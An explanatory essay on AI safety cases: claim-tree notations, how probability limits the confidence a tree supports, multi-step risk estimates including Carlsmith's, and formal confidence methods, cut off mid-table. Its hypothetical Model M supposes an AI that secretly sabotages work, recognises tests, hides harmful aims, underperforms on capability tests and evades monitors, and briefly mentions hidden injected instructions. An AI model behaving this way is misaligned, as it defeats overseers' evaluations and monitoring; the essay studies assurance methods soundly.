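# Can the structure of an argument hide how weak its evidence is?

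## Claim trees, safety cases and the notations used to draw them

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for treating a system as safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Nuclear operators, railways, aircraft makers and oil companies have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently taken up the idea for their models. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

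Many authors set the argument out as a claim tree, with a main claim at the top, subclaims below it that may split further, and evidence at the bottom. Supporters think the format helps readers find the weak points. Others suspect that a tidy diagram makes readers more confident in the evidence than the tests justify.

### An example: Model M

Suppose a company wants to put a new AI model, M, to work on its own code and research, and someone asks whether M might quietly damage that work. The company's answer, laid out as a claim tree, could look like this:

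- Model M will not cause severe harm by secretly sabotaging work inside the company.
  - M has no aim that would lead it to sabotage. (Evidence: alignment tests, which look for signs of harmful aims in M's behaviour.)
  - M lacks the skill. (Evidence: capability tests, which measure how well M can carry out sabotage when told to.)
  - Monitoring would catch an attempt in time. (Evidence: a monitoring trial, in which staff stage attempts and count how many the monitors catch.)

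Each of the four sentences is a claim, meaning a statement that is either true or false. The lower three are leaves, because they rest directly on evidence and not on further claims. A warrant is the reason a piece of evidence, or a set of subclaims, supports the claim above it. The tree omits the warrant for the capability tests, which might be that M performed at its full ability and that the tests covered the skills sabotage needs.

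A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, separates doubts that rebut from doubts that undercut. A log showing M planting a flaw in the company's code would rebut the claim that M has no such aim. Discovering that M can tell tests from real work would only undercut it, because M may still be harmless but the alignment tests no longer give much reason to think so. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe the traditional assurance case as a positive argument, with steps that build up to the main claim. Defeaters are a way to record doubts about that argument as well.

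An argument's steps can follow even when its premises are false. If M lacks the skill to sabotage anything, then M will not cause severe harm by sabotage, and that step holds even if M is in fact a superb saboteur. Logicians call a step deductive when the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion, and inductive when the premises only make the conclusion more likely. In the Model M tree, the upper steps come close to deductive and the steps from test results to leaves are inductive, so nearly all the doubt is at the bottom of the tree.

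The computer scientist John Rushby builds this division into his method. In *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), he proposes that assessors weigh the evidence at each leaf, accept the leaf as a premise once it crosses some threshold of credibility, and judge everything above it by logic. The procedure is clear, but after this step a leaf that barely crossed the threshold counts the same as one that cleared it easily.

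### Why AI developers took up safety cases

Safety cases grew out of accidents. Hawkins names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, regulators had mostly told firms which design rules to follow, and a firm could obey every rule without asking what might go wrong with its own plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a safety case, the system is assumed to be unsafe and the developer must argue otherwise.

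Buhl and colleagues think this suits AI because nobody can specify very far ahead which tests and safeguards a more capable model will need. A developer can commit to an outcome (no unacceptable risk) and then argue that each model meets it. A few months earlier, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer can make into four categories: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or credible AI advisors vouch for it. The Model M tree uses the first three.

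AI organisations took up safety cases quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues report. They also complain that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model at release, whereas safety engineers would start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired.

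### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of engineers, publishes the notation's rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The notation has six core elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | What it may link to |
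|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a sentence | Any element |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Goals, contexts, assumptions, justifications |
| Solution | Circle | The name of an item of evidence | Nothing |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition, or a document that fixes the scope | Nothing |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | Nothing |
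| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or a strategy | Nothing |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and lead to goals, strategies and solutions. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of" and lead to the other three elements. No chain of arrows may loop back, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument the author has not yet developed.

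The 2021 version added optional marks for doubt. A small solid square on an arrow refers to a separate argument about how much confidence that link deserves. A dashed arrow shows a challenge from a counter-claim or counter-evidence, and a cross over an element shows that a challenge has defeated it.

The argument for Model M meets the core rules of GSN if its four claims are in rectangles, its three bodies of evidence are in circles, solid arrows join them, and each element has an identifier. A tree would also meet the rules if its main claim rested on the single goal "M's logo is blue", with a photograph of the logo as its solution. The rules govern which shapes may connect and what grammatical form the text takes, but they don't cover the content of a claim or the quality of the evidence.

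SCSC acknowledges this: "The use of GSN itself does not establish the truth of that argument." Its guidance warns against leaps of faith between a claim and its support, and lists words that mean almost nothing until defined, including "appropriate", "effective" and "timely". Model M's "in time" has the same fault and would need a context box giving the time limit. But the guidance is only advice, so a drawing that ignores it is still valid GSN.

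Under the standard, an arrow from a goal to a circle means that the evidence is sufficient to establish the truth of the claim. The standard has no separate arrow for evidence that supports a claim without establishing it.

### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The other widely used notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from the London firm Adelard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds the two notations similar, with diagrams that differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. The larger difference is that GSN users concentrate on the structure, while CAE users concentrate on the justification for each step. An "argument" in CAE is one node of the diagram, and it holds the warrant. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that bridges the gap between the subclaims or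 evidence and the claim under investigation.

*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives a small set of standard steps from the structure of real cases. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists five: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, splitting a claim into parts, calculating one claim from others, and bringing in evidence.

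Splitting a claim into subclaims, or decomposition, usually needs a side-claim giving the conditions under which the split is sound. Rushby gives the example of an aeroplane, which can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, because safety depends on how the parts work together. A claim that software raises no runtime errors is better suited to being split by component.

Bloomfield and Rushby also split the step from evidence to claim in two. The lower claim describes the evidence, and the upper claim interprets it. For Model M, the lower claim might be "M failed 47 of 50 sabotage tasks" (an invented figure) and the upper claim "M lacks the skill". This makes the inference between them explicit, and someone has to defend it. Neither CAE nor GSN specifies how good that defence must be, though Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to measure how strongly the evidence favours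 the upper claim over its negation.

### All three boxes, or any one?

The Model M tree doesn't show whether the company needs all three leaves to be true or only one. SCSC reads subgoals as jointly sufficient, meaning that if all three hold, the main claim holds, but this is compatible with either answer.

The wording of the boxes suggests that any one of them is enough, since a model with no harmful aim will not sabotage anything, however skilled it is and however poor the monitoring. On that reading, the boxes are three separate barriers, and if one fails, the other two still support the case. If the company in fact needs all three, perhaps because the capability tests cover only some kinds of sabotage and the monitors watch for the others, then the case fails if any one of them does. Adding a fourth box would strengthen the case if one box is enough, but would add another way for it to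 fail if every box is needed.

GSN has a symbol for "1 of 3", a solid diamond, but it is used in reusable patterns, and authors normally resolve the choice before they deliver a case. In CAE, Bloomfield and Rushby treat "and" as the normal way to join subclaims and offer "or" as an option. Authors can also explain the logic in words in either notation. The Model M tree as drawn includes no such explanation, and core GSN does not require one.

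### Four ways to hide a weakness

Strong and weak evidence look the same at the leaves of the diagram. A monitoring trial with five staged attempts and one with five thousand both appear as a circle containing the same two words. Readers can follow the references to check the evidence, but the diagram doesn't show which to check first.

Argument diagrams can leave warrants unstated. SCSC treats strategies and justifications as optional, and its example diagram connects the top goal directly to two subgoals. Rushby worries that different readers will then supply different reasons. In the Model M tree, an engineer may take the alignment tests to show that M behaves well under observation, while a manager takes them to show that M behaves well in general. CAE is nominally stricter, but Feakins and colleagues point to a published CAE sketch for an AI system in which evidence is attached to a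 claim about cyberattacks with no argument between them.

A list of parts looks complete even when one is missing. Suppose the company splits "M lacks the skill" into planting bugs, corrupting data and leaking passwords. If M could also do harm by steering researchers toward bad experiments, the diagram would not show the omission. Rushby makes a similar point about an aircraft system that is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. This proves the system safe only if there are no other modes. The usual fix is to add an assumption, such as "All credible hazards have been identified" in SCSC's introductory example, but GSN defines an assumption as a statement without support.

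Qualifications on the evidence get lost as claims move up the tree. Suppose staff staged 40 attempts in one code base and the monitors caught 38. The leaf claim is "Monitoring would catch an attempt in time", which already omits the two misses and the fact that only one code base was tested. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work in the 1950s shaped these notations, gave every argument a qualifier. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern* describes this as the degree of force that the data lend to the claim. Core GSN has no qualifier element. An author can write the limit into the claim itself ("Monitoring would catch 9 in 10 attempts of the kinds tested"), and SCSC advises authors to scope their claims honestly when the evidence falls short. But they have to repeat the limit in each claim above, because a context box attached to a goal covers everything beneath that goal and nothing higher.

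A careful author can avoid all four within the rules. Experiments and audits can test how often authors do so in practice, and how far readers notice when they don't.

### "Uncertainty laundering"

The phrase "uncertainty laundering", which describes what critics fear, comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman, who was writing about the use of statistics. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, a comment on the American Statistical Association's March 2016 statement on p-values, Gelman (2016) wrote that people often present statistics as a kind of "alchemy that transmutes randomness into certainty". (A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect; by convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05.) He called this "uncertainty laundering", a process that starts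 from data and ends in "success as measured by statistical significance". He and Eric Loken had used nearly the same phrase, "laundering uncertainty", in *The AAA Tranche of Subprime Science*, a 2014 column in the magazine CHANCE.

Gelman was not writing about diagrams or safety arguments, so applying his phrase to claim trees stretches it, but two of his points carry over. First, he thought people could twist any method, not just p-values, to give the appearance of strong evidence. They might do so inadvertently, so laundering in his sense doesn't require a dishonest author. Second, his main example was a threshold, after which readers treat an uncertain result as settled. Readers treat a leaf in much the same way once an assessor has accepted it as a premise.

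### The case for structure

The opposing view is that prose hides weakness far better than any diagram. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a textbook chapter on argument maps, which are closely related to claim trees, holds that the flaws of a badly built map are easy to see, while dense prose can leave the reader with a vague sense of rigour. A thirty-page memo on Model M could spend most of its length on the alignment tests and mention the monitoring trial only in passing. In the tree, the trial has its own box, and a reviewer can ask what is in it. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect an explicit argument to make it easier for AI developers and outsiders to spot shortcomings in a risk assessment.

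Rushby took an example diagram from the GSN standard, about a control system and its software, and rewrote it as text, spelling out the assumptions and the justification at every step. Making the structure explicit in this way exposed an ambiguity that the neat diagram had hidden, which was whether the software was there to reduce the hazards or was itself a source of them. The two readings need different safety cases, and Rushby could not tell which one was meant.

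One worked example cannot show which effect is more common. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

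## Probability theory: how much confidence a claim tree can pass upward

Suppose the company's reviewers assign a confidence level to each of the three leaves of the Model M tree. They are 95% confident that M has no aim that would lead it to sabotage, 90% confident that it lacks the skill, and 90% confident that monitoring would catch an attempt in time. How confident they can be in the main claim depends on these numbers, but also on whether the case needs all three leaves or just one, and on whether the leaves tend to be false together.

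To illustrate the rules, suppose 100 equally likely situations fit everything the reviewers know. M has a harmful aim in 5 of them and the skill in 10, and monitoring would miss an attempt in 10. Doubt is one minus confidence, so the doubts about the leaves are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10.

### If the case needs all three leaves

By the product rule, the probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. A third claim adds another factor, its probability given the first two. If the leaves are independent, learning whether one is true doesn't change the reviewers' confidence in the others, so each factor is the confidence in that leaf. The reviewers multiply 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 and get 0.77.

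Reviewers rarely know that leaves are independent, but they can still calculate a minimum confidence. At least one leaf is false in at most 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 of the 100 situations, and in exactly 25 only if no two leaves are ever false together. All three leaves are therefore true in at least 75 situations, so the confidence is at least 0.75 however the leaves depend on one another. In general, the doubt about the whole can't exceed the sum of the doubts about the parts. Engineers call this the sum-of-doubts rule, and mathematicians call it the Fréchet lower bound. The confidence also can't exceed 0.90, because three claims can't all be true more often than the least probable of them is.

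Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the rule with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. Each match represents a claim, and the overlap represents the situations in which both claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the general theorem to Patrick Suppes. It adds that if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, nobody can improve on the minimum without knowing more about how the premises relate.

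The guaranteed minimum drops with each leaf the case needs, which is awkward for Rushby's threshold procedure. If the threshold is 0.95 and a case needs 20 leaves that only just pass, the product rule gives a confidence of 0.36, and the guaranteed minimum is zero. Edgington describes the same problem in the paradox of the preface, where an author believes each statement in her book but is also sure that the book contains a mistake.

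M might do no harm even if a leaf is false. So the argument alone supports a confidence of 0.77, but someone with other reasons to trust M could be more confident.

### If any one leaf is enough

Now the argument fails only if all three leaves are false. If the leaves are independent, the probability of failure is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, so the confidence is 0.9995.

Without independence, the guarantee is much weaker. M has a harmful aim in 5 of the 100 situations, and it could also have the skill and be able to evade the monitors in all 5. All three leaves would then be false in those 5 situations, so the guaranteed confidence is 0.95, the same as for the strongest leaf alone.

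So the same diagram, with the same numbers at the bottom, allows a doubt of 1 in 4 on one reading and 1 in 2,000 on the other.

Dependence between the leaves also has opposite effects on the two readings. If M can recognise tests, it could hide a harmful aim, underperform on the capability tests, and make its staged sabotage attempts easy to catch. Suppose this makes all three leaves false in 4 of the 100 situations, and that the leaves are otherwise independent, with the total doubt about each unchanged. If the case needs all three leaves, confidence rises from 0.77 to 0.83, because the failures now overlap. If any one leaf is enough, confidence falls from 0.9995 to 0.96, an 80-fold increase in doubt.

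AI developers face this problem with their safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes how the field increasingly relies on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that some can fail without disaster. The paper compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, extra layers would add no protection, but a diagram with one box per layer would not show this.

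### Adding the warrant

The arithmetic so far assumes that the leaves, if true, support the main claim. This assumption is the warrant for the top step, and the reviewers may doubt it. For example, M might have no harmful aim of its own but follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in the files it reads. Suppose the reviewers are 85% confident in the warrant.

The case needs the warrant on either reading, so the warrant acts as one more necessary claim. If it is independent of the other claims, the reviewers multiply by 0.85. If they don't know how the claims depend on each other, they subtract another 0.15 from the guaranteed minimum.

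| | Leaves only, independent | Leaves only, guaranteed | With warrant, independent | With warrant, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case needs all three leaves | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Any one leaf is enough | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The "any one is enough" case had the highest confidence and loses the most, with doubt rising from 1 in 2,000 to about 15 in 100. Adding leaves could not raise its confidence above 0.85, because they would all depend on the same warrant. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes choosing the formula according to how the subclaims relate, and gives a software example with the same pattern. Testing and automated code analysis, trusted at 95% and 90%, together give 99.5% confidence. Adding a side-claim that the two methods are different enough, held at 90%, lowers this to 89.5%.

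Since authors can leave the warrant unstated, the number that limits the whole case may belong to something that isn't in the diagram.

### How much a passed test adds

The reviewers' 0.95 confidence in M's aims needs evidence to support it. Suppose they were 80% confident that M had no harmful aim before the alignment tests, and M then passed. A model with no harmful aim would pass with probability 0.98, while one with a harmful aim would pass with probability 0.70, since it may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4.

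With a ratio of 1.4, a pass raises the reviewers' confidence that M has no harmful aim from 0.80 to about 0.85. By their estimate, 800 out of 1,000 models like M would have no harmful aim. Of those, 784 would pass, as would 140 of the other 200. The confidence after a pass is therefore 784/924, or about 0.85. It is quicker to calculate this with odds. A confidence of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying by 1.4 gives 5.6 to 1, or about 0.85.

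The reviewers would need a likelihood ratio of 4.75 to raise their confidence from 0.80 to 0.95, so models with harmful aims would have to fail the tests about four times in five. If the ratio is only 1.4, confidence in the leaf should be 0.85, and confidence in a case that needs all three leaves drops from 0.77 to 0.69. The diagram would still show a finished box over a circle marked "alignment tests".

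Running more tests helps only if they can catch models that the first one missed. With a second, independent test of the same quality, confidence would rise to 0.89. But a model that recognised the first test will probably recognise the second. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing to confidence, even though it appears in the diagram as another circle.

High confidence after a test can also come mostly from what people believed beforehand. The statistician I. J. Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, leaves out that prior confidence. In an illustration with made-up figures, Bloomfield and Rushby model software that passes its tests 98.5% of the time if it is correct and 33% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 3, which they consider rather poor. Confidence that the software is correct still reaches 99.5% after it passes,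 but their starting assumptions already implied 98.5%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these results assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, look at reports that put a tiny probability on a catastrophe. If a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, they argue, this is the risk given that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The probability people actually want is

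P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the bar means "given that". The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a chance of one in a thousand that it is flawed, and suppose that the catastrophe is unlikely even then, again one in a thousand. The second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

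Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is more likely to be too generous than too pessimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff miscalculate drug doses about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. These figures are rough proxies, since nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating three kinds of error separately: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may omit something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake.

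One test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster. No human argument is nearly that reliable. The article concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The actual risk could be lower, since a flaw in the assessment would not by itself make the collider dangerous.

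When the calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for middling probabilities the doubt might just as well lower the estimate, but there the correction hardly matters. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. Adding a box that reads "this argument is sound" wouldn't remove the problem, because the support for that box could also be flawed.

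The formula treats the doubtful warrant in the Model M case more fairly than multiplying by 0.85, which counts a failed warrant as no support at all. Suppose the reviewers think that even if the warrant fails, the chance of severe harm is only 10%. With the 1 in 2,000 figure for the leaves, the total risk is 0.0005 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or about 1.5%. That is much lower than 15%, but still about 30 times the risk calculated from the leaves alone.

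### Too many steps

Multiplying probabilities can also make the result too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

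Yudkowsky sees three mistakes behind such estimates. People fail to condition: they judge a late stage as if they had learned nothing from the early ones. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Conditioning is hard even for people who know they should do it. To match the markets, Silver would have needed about 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which would have seemed overconfident in advance.

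In a safety case, the first mistake can make a system look safer than it is. The reviewers got the 1 in 2,000 figure for Model M by multiplying the probabilities that M has the aim of sabotage (5%), has the skill for it (10%) and gets past the monitors (10%). But if M had secretly acquired a harmful aim, that would already be a surprise, and M might well also be more capable and better at evasion than anyone thought. If each 10% becomes 50% in that situation, the risk is 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 1 in 80.

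The third mistake can have the opposite effect when the steps are claims that all have to be true for M to be safe. A reviewer who is 90% confident that M lacks the skill might be asked about ten separate skills and say 95% for each. Multiplying those answers as if they were independent gives about 60%. The split has reduced the reviewer's confidence by a third without any new evidence about M.

Listing alternatives that are each sufficient inflates the final probability instead. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this reverse form of the multiple-stage fallacy. If ten independent safeguards each had a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 99.9%.

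Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he knew of no other route to success likely enough to matter. He admitted that his first attempt had too many categories for "other" failures, which together came to 75%. But he thought two examples were too few to condemn a method that businesses routinely use, with decent results, to predict what share of visitors will become customers. Experiments on decomposition give better evidence about the method than either man's examples.

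### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known dispute over a multi-step estimate in AI safety concerns Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021. The report estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's potential. It divides the estimate into steps, and the probability of each step is conditional on the steps before it.

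| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
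| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". With low and high guesses for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%. He also anticipated much of the criticism. People may not update enough on the earlier steps, the result may depend too much on how many steps there are, and the catastrophe could happen even if a step is false. But he warned that using very few steps, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide that several things must all go wrong.

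Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low and feared that it mostly reflected the format. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will say roughly 50% at each step. Whatever the subject, three steps then give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%, a range that includes Carlsmith's figure.

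Carlsmith had included a three-step version as a check, and it also came to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter. He had also reversed the argument, listing ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and got 95%. Soares didn't count this as a check, because any one of those ways was enough and such a list pushes the total up. He wanted survival broken into things that must all go right. His example required at least 20 more years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which makes survival only 22.5% likely.

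In his reply, Carlsmith held that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you is a chain of unlikely events, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. Where one underlying cause drives several steps, a good formulation makes that cause its own step. He thought three steps was close to the minimum for the AI argument, and he doubted that most of the risk lay in scenarios outside his list. Much also depends on whether humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions to survive, which is far from certain.

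Soares agreed that some arguments require many things and others offer many routes, but he still thought Carlsmith had treated survival as the wrong kind. Soares's own estimates are a small example of the effect that worried him. For the three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then tried the six-step version and got 69%. These were one person's quick guesses, but splitting the question lowered his answer by eight percentage points even though he knew about the fallacy.

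Eight points is small next to the gap between 5% and 77%, so most of the disagreement must be about AI, not format. Still, the exchange suggests a useful check: estimating the same claim with several splits, including one that starts from the opposite conclusion, and investigating any differences between the answers.

Once the reviewers have settled the logic, the warrant and the numbers, probability theory fixes the least and the most confidence that the Model M tree can support. The bare diagram includes none of the three, and with the figures used here it is compatible with any confidence from 0.60 to 0.9995. Theory can't predict how confident a reader will be within that range, or whether a tidy layout pushes confidence towards the top, so answering those questions takes experiments with people.

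## Formal logic and calculated confidence tested with counterexamples

Some engineers want to rely less on the reader's judgement. One proposal is to write the argument in symbols so that a program can check every step. Another is to rate each piece of evidence and calculate from those ratings how confident to be in the main claim. Critics have tested both methods by building arguments for which they give a plainly wrong answer. Such counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often.

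### Twenty papers on formal arguments

Graydon surveyed twenty papers in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that proposed making safety or security arguments more formal. Some proposed only strict rules for drawing argument diagrams, while eleven proposed translating at least part of the content into symbolic, deductive logic. Six stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence for this. They also did not establish that there was a problem for formal logic to solve. The only attempt to do so cited a review of three real safety arguments, but none of the kinds of fallacy in that review was strictly an error of logical form.

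Graydon credits Rushby, who wrote some of the surveyed papers, as the only author to acknowledge that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed to be tested by experiments. Rushby had some reason for hope, since theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs. He wanted machines to check the logic so that expert reviewers could focus on the parts that need judgement. Graydon selected the papers alone, and the newest is from 2014, so he may have missed good evidence, or some may have appeared since.

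### The Desert Bank proof

To show what a program can miss, Graydon wrote a short proof in Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from facts and rules. In English, its premises are:

- Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is next to a river.
- If one thing is a kind of another, it is next to whatever the other is next to.

Prolog derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. "Bank" means a company that looks after money in the first premise and the edge of a river in the second, but the program uses the same symbol for both. The proof would work equally well with "x17" instead of "bank".

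Philosophers call this error equivocation. It is an informal fallacy because finding it requires knowing what the words mean. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the argument's form, which remains even if meaningless symbols replace all the names. The table gives examples of both kinds from a possible argument for Model M.

| Error | Example | Visible in the symbols alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing an "if" | If M lacks the skill, it will fail the tests. M failed, so it lacks the skill. | Yes |
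| Assuming the conclusion | "M will not cause severe harm" is one of its own premises. | Yes |
| Contradictory premises | M has internet access in one leaf and has none in another. | Yes |
| One word with two meanings | "Sabotage" means deliberate damage in a leaf and any damage in the main claim. | No |
| A false rule | Any model that passes the alignment tests has no harmful aim. | No |
| A missing part | The list of dangerous skills leaves one out. | No |

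A program that only checks whether each step is valid would miss some of the errors marked "yes." It would accept a circular argument, because a claim follows from itself, and an argument from contradictory premises, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

False rules are a particular danger because an author can always add one to complete a proof. Graydon's example is a rule that code meets its deadlines if it has passed review and its unit tests. A checker would apply that rule like any other. He also doubts that reviewers could safely read only the informal parts and leave the rest to the machine. For example, someone may have measured a program's running time on the false assumption that nothing interrupts it. Whether this matters depends on how the argument uses the measurement.

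### Why proof checking works better in mathematics

Formalizing an argument can also expose its errors. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

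So experts do make mistakes that a proof checker catches, and long safety cases probably contain some too. The work also weakens one of Graydon's concerns, the human effort needed to put an argument into formal logic. If agents can formalize 15,000 pages in under a month, formalizing a safety case should be easy by comparison.

But the symbols in a safety case have to stand for things in the world. A definition settles what mathematicians mean by a simple group, but "M lacks the skill" is a claim about an actual model, and someone has to test the model to find out whether it is true. In a paper included in Graydon's survey, Brunel and Cazin turn the claim that a drone's "Detect and Avoid function is correct" into a formula about d, the distance to an obstacle. Roughly, whenever d falls below a minimum, it must rise above the minimum again without first reaching zero. A program can work out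 what follows from this formula, but it can't check whether d in the real drone is the distance to every obstacle or only to those its sensors have picked up.

A machine-checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as both are written. For the classification theorem, this removes nearly all the doubt, and readers mainly need to check that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. For Model M, it covers the upper steps of the tree, where there was already little doubt. Proofs about software fall between these two cases. Engineers can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification, because both are already symbols, but the proof doesn't show whether the specification describes safe behaviour.

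Formal logic could also make weak points harder for people to see. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use safety cases, and many of them can't read symbolic logic. Graydon proposed testing this by giving readers formal and informal versions of the same argument and measuring their speed and comprehension.

### Twelve ways of calculating confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods that turn ratings of the evidence into a figure for confidence in the main claim. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each one. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which assign separate numbers to belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The last takes a weighted average.

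Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's own worked example. They then changed the example and looked for an implausible result, keeping the original weights and rules so that nobody could blame them for misusing the method. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. They couldn't reproduce a worked example for two of the other three, and the third method's example was hard to vary.

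### Good evidence that hides bad evidence

One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. The argument's main claim is that the designers have dealt with all 21 of a system's identified hazards. For each hazard, the analyst gives three numbers that add up to 1: how far the evidence supports the claim that the hazard is under control, how far it counts against that claim, and how much is uncertain. Support is 0.8 for each of the first 20 hazards, which rely on formal proofs, and about 0.815 for the last, which relies on testing and an analysis of possible faults. The method then averages these figures with equal weights, as Ayoub and colleagues did in their own example.

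Suppose someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it was meant to show. To model this, Graydon and Holloway cut support for that leaf to 0.05 and raised the evidence against it to 0.90.

| Version of the argument | Support for the main claim |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
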